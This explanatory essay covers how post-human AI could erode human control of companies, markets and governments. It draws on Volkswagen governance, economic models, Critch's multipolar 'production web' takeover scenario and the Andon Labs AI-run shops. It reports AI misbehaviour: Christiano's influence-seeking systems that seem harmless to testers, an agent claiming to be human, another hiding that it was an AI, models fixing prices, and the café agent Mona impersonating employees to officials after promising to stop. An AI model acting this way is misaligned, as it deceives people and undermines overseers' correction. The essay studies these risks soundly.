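# Post-human AI and human control of companies, markets and governments

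## How people control companies, markets and governments today

Post-human AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, including strategy, negotiation and management. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines the similar idea of "superintelligence" as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas post-human AI need only be better. Some researchers expect that such systems could come to make the main decisions of companies, markets and governments without any revolt. They expect owners and officials to hand over decisions one at a time, because those who did would outcompete those who did not. How much control people would lose depends on how they control these institutions now.

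### A car plant in Emden

About 7,700 people work at Volkswagen's plant in Emden, Germany, and the company's managers have no model for them to build from 2031, according to dpa-AFX's *VW baut ID. Tiguan in Emden*. Plants in Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm face the same gap between 2031 and 2034. Volkswagen Group puts its surplus capacity in Europe at more than 500,000 vehicles, and its managers want to cut about 50,000 positions worldwide.

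In a large German company, an executive board runs the business, and a supervisory board oversees it and must approve its major decisions. At Volkswagen, employee representatives hold half the supervisory seats and the state of Lower Saxony holds two more (McHugh, *Much better than feared outcome*, 2026), so together they can outvote everyone else. A 1960 law on the company also requires a two-thirds majority of the supervisory board for building or moving a plant. In July 2026 the chief executive, Oliver Blume, failed to win the supervisory board's approval for his plan, as Volkswagen Group acknowledged in *Future Plan* (2026).

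Eight weeks later the same board approved the plan unanimously. Amann and Steitz, in *Fear and compromise*, describe what happened in between, citing people with knowledge of the talks. The executive board resolved to call an extraordinary shareholder meeting if the supervisory board refused again. Without the supervisory board's consent, such a meeting could have approved the job cuts and split off divisions in a way that reduced Lower Saxony's power. Years of lawsuits would probably have followed. Blume met the state's premier, Olaf Lies, and the supervisory board's chairman, Hans Dieter Pötsch, who also runs the largest shareholder, Porsche SE. The heads of the works council and the union IG Metall joined them. The managers got their job cuts but postponed the split.

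The vote did not settle what happens to Emden. The managers owe the supervisory board a concept for the European plants by the end of June 2027, and several groups can still push on it:

- Workers can strike. Pay talks were about to begin in November 2026, with IG Metall asking for 5% and the company wanting to discuss 12,000 further job cuts, according to dpa-AFX's *VW-Chef Blume will schnelle Lösungen für bedrohte Werke*.
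- Customers can buy what Emden makes. The plant has just started on the electric ID. Tiguan, with several thousand orders in hand, and rising European demand for electric cars had already led the company to plan higher output there.
- Voters in Lower Saxony, the second-largest shareholder, go to the polls in 2027, as a report carried by Euronext points out.
- The state can put up money. In Osnabrück, where Volkswagen will stop making cars in 2027, Lower Saxony and an investor plan to take over the plant for defence work and keep about 1,400 of its 1,800 jobs until at least the end of 2029, according to Eurofound's *Volkswagen, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2024), a factsheet that the agency has since updated.

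A national parliament can go further than any of them. In March 2025 British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, announced a consultation on closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The site was losing around £700,000 a day and 2,700 jobs were at risk, according to The Engineer's *Emergency law passed to protect UK steelmaking*. On 12 April Parliament passed a law that let the government direct the company's board and workforce, S&P Global reported. Nearly a year later, ministers still held those powers and told Parliament that officials remained on site (UK Parliament, *British Steel*, 2026).

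### The problem of delegation

Whether to give Emden another model is a strategic decision, meaning one that fixes many of an organisation's later choices, such as what to make, whom to buy from or where to invest. Most owners of a large company delegate such decisions, giving another party the power to decide on their behalf.

Human control is people's ability to understand, correct and stop a decision in practice. A legal right to do so is not enough. At Scunthorpe, the new law gave ministers the right to keep the furnaces burning, but they also needed officials at the site, money for wages and raw materials, and workers who knew how to run a blast furnace.

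Delegation creates a difficulty that economists call the principal–agent problem, the principal being the person who delegates. The manager knows more about the business than the owner and may want something different. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, writes the gap as

D = U − W

where U is the objective that the delegate pursues and W is the welfare of the principal, on a common scale. If D is zero for every possible outcome, the delegate wants exactly what is good for the principal. AI researchers use the word alignment for a related match, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its owner or user intends.

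Perrier extends the formula to chains. Citizens choose a premier, who helps to oversee a chief executive, who appoints a plant manager, who might one day put an AI system in charge of purchasing. The gap between that system's objective and the citizens' welfare is the sum of the gaps that each link adds, some of which may cancel out. But a system that serves the plant manager perfectly still inherits the gaps further up the chain, so aligning an AI with its immediate user does not determine whose interests it ultimately serves.

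The same gap matters for markets. A standard result in economics, the first welfare theorem, holds that under strict conditions nobody can improve on the outcome of a competitive market for one person without making another worse off. The usual proof assumes that the person who chooses is also the person whose welfare counts. When delegates choose instead, Perrier can recover the theorem only by adding conditions, including that the principal's budget carries the full cost of the delegate's divergence. This mathematical result describes what a market would need and gives no estimate of how far real markets fall short.

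Volkswagen has this knowledge gap even though employee representatives hold half the seats on its supervisory board. In November 2026 the managers cancelled a large project to modernise production in Wolfsburg. *Volkswagen-Aktie* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that Daniela Cavallo, who heads the works council, called this a flagrant breach of the 2024 wage settlement. She listed what she did not know, including the effect on staffing and output, and had to demand the details.

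### Which tools of control would weaken

Owners manage this gap with contracts, audits, dismissal and the courts. These tools work fairly well when the manager is a person about as fast and capable as the overseer. They would not all fail at once if the manager were much faster and more capable.

Audits look the most exposed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI decision-makers could produce work and audit trails that people find increasingly hard to check alone, leading them to use AI auditors. These may help, but people would be delegating to the auditors too, and somebody would have to know whether the auditors' objectives diverge from those of the people relying on them.

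Approval in advance can be too slow for systems that act quickly. Volkswagen's supervisory board, for example, needed eight weeks to get from one vote to the next. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) find it unclear how human oversight would work for systems whose decisions are too fast or too hard to understand. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms without sufficient oversight brought down share prices over about 36 minutes.

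How well a contract works depends on what its drafters foresaw, and a delegate that outthinks them will find more of the cases they missed. Courts act after the damage is done, and they work partly by deterrence. A manager who cheats may lose their career or go to prison, but it is hard to see what would deter software in the same way. Judges could still hold its owners or developers responsible, provided someone can reconstruct what it did.

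Dismissal should weaken less than other controls, because an owner can remove a manager without understanding it. In some ways an AI manager would be easier to dismiss than a human one, since it would have no severance pay and no allies on the board. But the owner would need a replacement. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an economy in which essential infrastructure and markets depend on AI, people have lost the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would do intolerable harm, as switching off a power grid would today. The company's articles would still give owners the right to dismiss an AI manager, but they could not use it without causing that harm.

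All of this is conjecture about AI systems that would have to be far more capable than the people overseeing them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a mechanism but give no measurements, and Bernardi and colleagues explicitly decline to say how likely their scenario is. They suggest several remedies. Governments could keep AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines, or require a person to take part in certain decisions. Agencies could also remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical positions, on the model of antitrust enforcement. Several of these remedies depend on people telling good decisions from bad ones, which they may not be able to do when overseeing such systems.

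Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition would lead overseers to allow this, because firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that accept it. Volkswagen has faced a mild version of that pressure without AI being involved. As part of the September deal, its supervisory board agreed to limit its approval rights to matters important to the whole group, in order to speed up governance. Volkswagen Group describes the new thresholds as standard practice among Germany's largest listed companies, so the change may just turn an unusually strong board into an ordinary one. Still, the board itself voted for the change at a time when Chinese rivals and American tariffs were reducing profits.

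### Formal rights and being needed

People influence institutions through formal rights, such as votes, shares, board seats and statutes. They also have influence because institutions need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers or customers, and would be hurt if they refused. The two sources usually occur together, but car buyers influence Volkswagen without having a seat on its board. Cavallo used both in November, when she said that her side would demand answers through the supervisory board and that production of the current Golf would not leave Wolfsburg until her side had them.

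If the Emden plant gets no new car model, its workers will have the same legal rights in 2031 as they have today, but a strike there would cost the company little because the plant would have nothing to build. The workers would have to rely on colleagues elsewhere in the group whose work still mattered to the company.

Scunthorpe is the more hopeful case for whether formal rights can protect people whom nobody needs. Parliament overrode an owner that wanted to shut the furnaces, saving jobs in a business that was losing money every day. But it is an imperfect test, because the government needed the steelworkers to keep domestic steel production uninterrupted.

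Post-human AI would directly weaken the second source of human control. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a state's influence has historically depended on its wealth and population size, and that AI agents could turn capital into labour, so that power would depend on the quality of a country's AI and the number of its chips. They are writing about rivalry between states, but the same reasoning implies that a government whose revenue and army no longer depended on its citizens would have less reason to listen to them. Citizens would then have to rely on their formal rights alone. Those who warn of gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over economy, state and culture, doubt that these rights would be enough. Others are more optimistic about control through ownership, because the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, does not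 depend on anyone's work.

### Tool, delegate and actor

How much of this applies to an AI system depends on the role people give it. Perrier treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and three of the roles he distinguishes are enough here.

A planner at Volkswagen who asks a program to forecast demand for the ID. Tiguan, and then decides how many to build, is using a tool, and the ordinary picture of control still holds. If the company instead told an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments and software) to find parts suppliers and sign the orders, the agent would be a delegate, and the problem of the gap between U and W would apply to it in full. An AI system is an actor when it goes beyond individual tasks and shapes the market or institution itself, for instance by moving the prices that other firms must take, or by selecting the information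 on which a board or an electorate decides.

The usual tools of control work poorly on actors. An owner can dismiss a delegate, but an actor affects people who never hired it and have no contract with it. Perrier therefore links this role to problems of manipulation, verification and liability. He treats whether an AI system has welfare of its own as a separate question, since a system can be powerful without having interests that count morally.

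A system's job title is a poor guide to its role. If nobody has the time or knowledge to check the advice of an "advisory" system, that system is in practice a delegate.

Perrier, writing in 2026, cites language-model agents that plan on their own over long horizons as examples of AI that is more than a tool. He does not claim that any current system is conscious or has welfare of its own. He also notes that designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A company can therefore hand a decision to an AI system before post-human AI exists, even if the system is worse at it than the person who used to make it.

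Three questions remain. The first is whether strategic decisions pass to AI or people keep making them and use AI as a tool. Some direct evidence comes from places where AI agents already run shops or set prices. The second is who benefits if the decisions pass to AI, which could be the owners, the state, or people who have no capital and whose work nobody needs. The evidence on this is mostly economic models and the history of states that depend on oil revenue. The third is whether rival owners can keep their own systems under control when each is afraid of falling behind the others.

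## A scenario in which AI runs companies that trade with one another

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagines one company after another handing its decisions to AI, which could end in human extinction. He calls the resulting network of AI-run companies the production web. "Multipolar" means that many companies and AI systems hold power, rather than a single system taking over.

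### The production web

In this scenario, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing software firms turn it into "management assistants". These tools analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and internal communications, and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers then find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

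A board in this scenario may adopt the software simply because rivals that use it are pulling ahead, without wanting people to lose control. Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader, imagines that the automated companies respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively.

These advantages matter most when both sides of a deal have them, so a small economy forms among the most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities. Manufacturers that can build almost anything with robots join them, and together they cover enough of the supply chain to operate without outside companies. One of them develops software that improves the management software. Within a few years most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow for them, and auditors can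 no longer trace their payments.

People benefit at first because the companies sell them an abundance of goods at very low prices. The low prices also make it hard to act against the companies, since competition law is based on harm to consumers. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

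Critch tells the story in four versions, all with the same ending, to show how little the outcome depends on who does what. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. In the fastest, software organisations trade in a digital currency. They have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and by the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, which keeps the public happy.

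He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that carries on regardless of who performs each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who leads. Competition keeps the production web going in a similar way, because a company that holds back loses business to the others. Each company pursues something like maximum production in its own industry, and their combined activity causes the damage, without any single AI system having to intend it.

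This scenario is a story, and Critch attaches no probability to it. Its early steps need little more than ordinary competition and better software. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that organisations are rapidly deploying AI agents, and a few companies have let such agents run real shops. Letting agents choose a company's strategy would go much further than this, and there is no similar evidence for the later steps.

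### Companies without customers, owners without control

Critch credits an earlier version of the idea to Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families and its chief executive wants a yacht. The final customer is a mother who wants to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces these people one by one. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software runs the business and an automated fund owns it. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could show all the usual signs of growth without serving any human purpose.

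Alexander doubts that an economy could easily become this detached from people. He imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, so that the two could trade with each other forever. But he sees no reason for anyone to finance such a loop, because the first companies must sell to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on. He also expects people to remain the "stockholders of last resort", however many funds own other funds.

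The link could still break by accident. There might be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the nearest consumer, each serving the next imperfectly. If, for illustration, each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, only about 37% would remain after a hundred layers. Alexander does not expect this future. He thinks superintelligence is more likely to emerge suddenly in a laboratory, before anyone could build an economy around it.

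Neither writer explains in detail why a company's software would pursue something that its owners do not want. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, offers two reasons. One is that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. People can use it to learn how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not how to help that person decide whether they should. Machine learning would widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Companies would use profit as a measure of their value to customers, and eventually the most profitable strategies would be manipulation, extortion and the capture of regulators. Investors would get richer on paper while their advisers manipulated them into thinking that their money was changing the world.

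Christiano's other reason is that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would perform well in training because that would help them gain influence. Testers who favoured systems that seemed harmless would also favour influence-seekers that had learned to seem harmless. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. If they became common, a war or a serious cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures from which people could not recover. People could also lose control quietly. For example, military leaders might issue an order one day and find that nobody carries it out.

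In the production web, competition might leave owners unable to stop even when they see a problem. Christiano adds a reason they might not notice it. People really would be getting richer for a while, and he expects well-informed observers to disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

### Why owners would hand over strategy

These scenarios all assume that companies gain by automating their decisions. Two theoretical papers for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, examine when that would be true.

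Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, adds an AI to a model by the economist Van den Steen, who defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". A retail chain, for example, must choose its markets, store format and products. Each choice earns more if it suits conditions outside the company, and more still if it fits the other choices. Different managers make these choices and may disagree even when they have the same information. A strategist studies one of the decisions and then either imposes or recommends a choice.

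How much the company gains by letting the strategist impose the choice depends partly on coordination between decisions and partly on accuracy. For a decision that the strategist would judge on its own merits, the accuracy part is

importance of the decision × (s − r × m)

where s is the strategist's confidence of being right, m is the manager's, and r is the probability that the manager follows a recommendation. In other words, s stands for the strategist's information and r for its credibility.

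Gans works through two decisions at a manufacturer. On the supply chain, the AI has a confidence of 0.9 and the managers 0.8, and the managers follow its advice 85% of the time. The bracketed term is then 0.22. On whether to enter a new market, the AI has a confidence of 0.7 and the managers 0.6, but they follow its advice only 40% of the time, so the term is 0.46. For a human strategist making the second decision, it is 0.32. (Gans prints 0.16, an error that does not change the ranking.) Giving the AI formal authority is therefore worth more where its judgment is less reliable, because the managers usually follow its advice on the supply chain anyway.

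A board could use Gans's r to tell when an "advisory" AI has in practice become a delegate, by checking how often managers reject the AI's advice. Gans does not draw this conclusion himself.

Gans assumes that AI is better where data is plentiful and that people are better at judgment, though he admits that this extrapolates from stereotypes. Post-human AI would be better than people at both. He also assumes that the strategist wants to maximize the company's earnings, minus the cost of the strategist's own investigations, so his model doesn't cover an AI strategist with other aims.

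In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether this would still be true if AI could do all human cognitive work. They use the property rights theory of the firm. Contracts cannot cover every situation, and in this theory whoever owns an asset decides what happens in the situations left out. Ownership therefore affects how much effort each side puts in beforehand.

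Take a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. If a manager owns her café, she has something to fall back on when talks with headquarters fail, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that value that she could realise alone. Under the bargaining rule in the model, her work with headquarters has a weight of 1/6 in her incentives, and what she could earn alone has a weight of 1/2. Central ownership multiplies the first term by λ and removes the second. It is certain to be more efficient if

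λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

So if a manager could realise 20% of the value alone, it is enough for coordination to raise that value by more than 60%.

Hayek's argument applies when the manager's knowledge cannot leave her head. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the ovens, and taking them away only weakens her incentives. AI changes this by turning more of her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. It also lets headquarters handle more cafés at once. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about K of them, the condition becomes

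λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 20%, central ownership wins if λ is above about 12 when headquarters can handle only ten cafés, or above 1.2 when it can handle all 100. It might also win at lower values of λ.

Some of this happened before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its stores when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find such trends consistent with their theory, but warn that they may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

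Their model supports only part of Critch's story. It explains why headquarters would take over decisions from café managers, but people could still own and run the headquarters. It also predicts fewer and larger companies, while the production web consists of many companies that trade with each other. However, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give reasons why AI decision-makers might stay separate, including communication delays and the inability of even machines to write contracts that cover every situation.

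### How growth turns into market share

Suppose that AI-run firms have 10% of a market and that their sales grow by 10% a year, while sales at firms run by people grow by 5%. Sales at the AI-run firms start at one-ninth of the others' sales, so they reach half the market after t years, where

(1.10/1.05)^t = 9

This gives about 47 years. If AI-run firms grew by 50% a year against 5%, they would need only about 6.

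In the slower case, firms run by people would have grown tenfold by the time their share of the market fell to half, so their owners might feel little pressure to change. In the faster case, the whole market would have to grow to about 2.4 times its size in six years. If demand did not grow that fast, the AI-run firms would have to take customers from firms run by people, which could then no longer grow by 5% a year.

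The biggest omission is that companies can switch to AI management. In Critch's story, they mostly adopt the software instead of going bankrupt. If the growth rates stay at 10% and 5%, but a tenth of the business still run by people moves to AI management each year, AI-run firms would reach half the market in about 5 years instead of 47. In this example, switching matters far more than the difference in growth.

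The calculation also assumes that the difference in growth rates never changes, but firms run by people could use AI as a tool and catch up. If keeping people in charge slowed growth by only half a percentage point, so that the rates were 10% and 9.5%, AI-run firms would need about 480 years to reach half the market without switching. The result therefore depends heavily on how much human control slows a company's growth, which neither Critch nor the two economic papers estimate.

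An AI-run company's power also depends on more than its market share. One with half a market might have an attentive board that can overrule the AI, while a much smaller one that supplied everyone else's electricity could be very hard to stop.

### Whether people could stop it

Shareholders could dismiss an AI manager that served them badly if they noticed, but they would probably replace it with another AI that faced the same competitors. Critch argues that shutting down one system or one company would not stop the process. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to having 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humanity. Such employees would be as hard to do without as the AI systems Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, and they could also block any attempt to undo the delegation.

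Alexander's point about demand is harder to answer. If all production serves consumers or shareholders, companies should not be able to disregard people. But companies can buy from one another for a long time before any consumer benefits. A company that reinvests all its profits orders steel and robots today, and its shareholders accept this because they expect a payout later. Whether that production serves people then depends on shareholders eventually demanding their money and on courts enforcing the claim. In Christiano's scenario, shareholders would be content with wealth on paper. Critch says that the companies eventually no longer need to appease people, but he does not explain how they would escape their shareholders' claims, which looks like the largest gap in his story.

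A law could require a person to approve strategic decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that rules on mergers, professional licences and human oversight in fields such as health and finance already limit centralisation. They add that people may prefer a human judge or therapist. A rule that applied to every company in a market would also remove the advantage of automating first.

Critch answers that countries compete as well. In the version where banks automate, some governments loosen their rules to attract production web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then follow or fall behind. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, but governments see no way to achieve one without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Alexander adds that a highly intelligent company ordered to make money and obey local rules would look for and find loopholes.

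Still, a company that moves to a lax country may want to sell in a strict one, so large markets that kept the same rules would have some leverage. Critch does not think competition always works against people, and he endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for a market in regulatory solutions that could keep pace with AI. But human approval would add little if managers accepted nearly everything the AI recommended.

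The most fundamental objection is that an AI loyal to its owner would warn them where the competition was heading, since owners need oxygen too. The owners could then agree on limits, much as nuclear powers have so far avoided a nuclear war. If this is right, the production web ends in extinction only when many AI systems fail to serve their own owners, and the main task is to align each system with the people who use it. Critch's story gives this view some support, because the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that nobody in the story seems to understand.

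But even loyal systems might not be enough. If only one owner heeds the warning, that owner loses business to the others, and each step towards automation may look too small to justify an international agreement. Owners might also trust an AI's forecast about competition because it had been right about other things, even if it was bad at forecasting competition. Critch recommends that developers give AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people, and that society reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to interact. He acknowledges that more work is needed to establish what level would be tolerable in any given industry.

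## Shops managed by AI agents in San Francisco and Stockholm

In Critch's story, managers find that software can direct their staff without them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, has tried this on a very small scale by giving AI agents real money and a business to run. It began with vending machines, and in April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. According to the Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), the company has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and says it is preparing for a future in which AI runs organisations autonomously. Such a company benefits from publicity, and in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing. Still, Andon Labs has itself published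 many of its agents' worst mistakes.

### Vending machines, real and simulated

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model's instructions described it as the owner of the business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees goaded it into selling products, including tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

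A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), followed in December. By then the shop had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It did better business, but customers could still easily sway the agent. Anthropic had also put a chief executive above the shopkeeper. If CalcSnippets, a secondary site, reports Anthropic's figures correctly, discounts fell by roughly 80% after that change, while revenue had reached only $2,649 of a $15,000 target for the quarter. Because the model and the management structure both changed, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

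In an experiment at the *Wall Street Journal*, also set up by Andon Labs, reporters manipulated a vending agent as Anthropic's staff had, and got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Most shoppers do not try this hard to exploit a shop. But a large company run by an agent this easily persuaded would lose far more than a small shop, because its suppliers and customers would have much more to gain from exploiting it.

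By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could ask Andon Labs to refill a machine for a fee.

These machines grew out of a simulation, Vending-Bench, which lets researchers give many models the same task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. One model runs a vending business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. The main score is the average of five runs. Each run uses many millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the simulation mainly tests whether a model can keep to a sensible plan for a long time.

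Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would earn about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 over the year. When Gemini 3 Pro overtook Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025, both were still far below that. Andon Labs thought models were getting better at staying coherent but did not yet apply the analytical skills needed for a top score.

In August 2026 it published results from a competitive version, in which three models ran vending machines on the same simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This figure can't be compared with the $63,000 because the three models shared customers and some tried to fix prices.

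### Andon Market

FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes Andon Labs' launch announcement for the shop, which says that running vending machines had become too easy for the best models, though reporters had bankrupted one of those machines only a few months earlier.

Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of the city, and gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card and internet access. Luna had to open a shop for less than $100,000 and make a profit. SFist (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that the founders did not expect the business to be lucrative.

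Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. It hired a contractor to build the furniture. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two. The shop opened on 1 April with candles, books and art prints that Luna had designed. Customers tell Luna what they want over a corded phone, and Luna creates the transaction on an iPad. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* also describes early mistakes. Luna bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It forgot to schedule anyone to work, so the shop stayed closed for three days.

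Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. One applicant apologised for not being able to see Luna's face because its camera seemed to be off, and Luna then explained that it had no face. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes this exchange and also reports that Luna applied for a loan.

The rent is about $7,500 a month. In April the founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and made $2,000 in sales. At about the same time, several outlets reported a loss of $13,000, which is the difference between those two numbers. If the loss was calculated that way, it counts unsold stock as worthless and leaves out rent, wages and the cost of running the AI.

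Correct estimates of the shop's losses can therefore differ widely. One may count how much of its $100,000 budget Luna has spent, and another what Andon Labs has lost on the whole project. Rent alone comes to $270,000 over the three years, so the budget could not have covered the lease. By the end of September, six months' rent had cost $45,000, regardless of Luna's own spending.

Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life. That looks too low if it meant sales. It comes to $15,000 over a 30-day month, and rent takes half. Two full-time employees work a total of about 350 hours a month, so the other half would pay them around $21 an hour and leave nothing to buy stock. The shop was far from $500 a day anyway, averaging about $140 even if it took its first $2,000 in just two weeks.

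Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were closer to right. A reporter from SFGate, a local news site, visited the shop in September, and the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated the reporter's verdict that the shop had no customers and nothing useful, and was losing money fast.

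Backlund had already suggested a reason in April, when he told Good Morning America that Luna could buy items, set reasonable prices and find staff, but that making a profit perhaps took something more strategic. A shop in an expensive district has to give people a reason to come in, and curiosity about the AI manager may bring most customers in only once.

### How Luna dismissed an employee

Six days before hiring its first staff, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. According to TechFeed's Japanese digest of a report in The Decoder, one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. The employee also bought personal snacks with the company card and left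 the shop floor without permission.

Luna had forgotten its own handbook. Staff at Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its policies and review the employee's record, and it then decided to dismiss the employee. Luna suggested giving the news in a conversation, so a person delivered it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* treats the forgotten handbook as the interesting part of the story.

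In August 2026, Andon Labs announced the dismissal as the first it knew of by an AI boss. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act, but said the event had changed its view because it had not been sure current models would make such a decision.

It is hard to say how much of the decision was Luna's. Language models tend to agree with the people who prompt them, and an employer who asks a manager to review someone's lateness is hinting at an answer. In Gans's model an AI advises managers, whereas here people prompted the AI, and nobody knows how often Luna would have rejected their hints. Andon Labs could test this by asking Luna to review a punctual employee in the same words. If Luna recommended dismissal again, it would be doing little more than approving what people had hinted at.

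On the other hand, the written rules gave strong grounds for dismissal, and many human managers would have acted sooner. The remaining staff did not seem intimidated. One of them told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He was more bothered that Luna was failing to make the shop profitable.

Luna held the manager's powers but seldom used them without a prompt, which is close to the opposite of the production web. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs thinks such agents follow direct instructions well but struggle to retain knowledge for long and to act on their own initiative.

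### The café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of a little over $21,000. Its manager is Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. The Associated Press reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for baristas.

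Many Swedish businesses and authorities identify people through BankID, a digital identity that Mona does not have, so it favoured suppliers that did not ask for it. For example, it signed a three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall without comparing prices, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. It also applied to the police for outdoor seating and sent a sketch of the proposed seating, although it had never seen the street. The police returned the application for correction.

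While applying for an alcohol licence, Mona wrote to officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that they would take a real person more seriously. When its operators objected, it promised to stop, but soon afterwards it sent another message in a different employee's name. This is the clearest failure of human control in either shop, since people noticed the problem and corrected it, but the correction did not last. Mona may have forgotten the promise, as it forgot much else, or it may have given more weight to getting the licence.

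In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too quickly. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the baristas put the strangest deliveries on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Other orders included 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

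Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. She said in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) that once an old order drops out of the window, Mona forgets having placed it. That would explain repeat orders, and perhaps the days when Mona ordered bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It does not explain the eggs, where Mona needed information that the baristas had about what the kitchen could do. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies well here, although a chain of cafés could write down what is in each kitchen.

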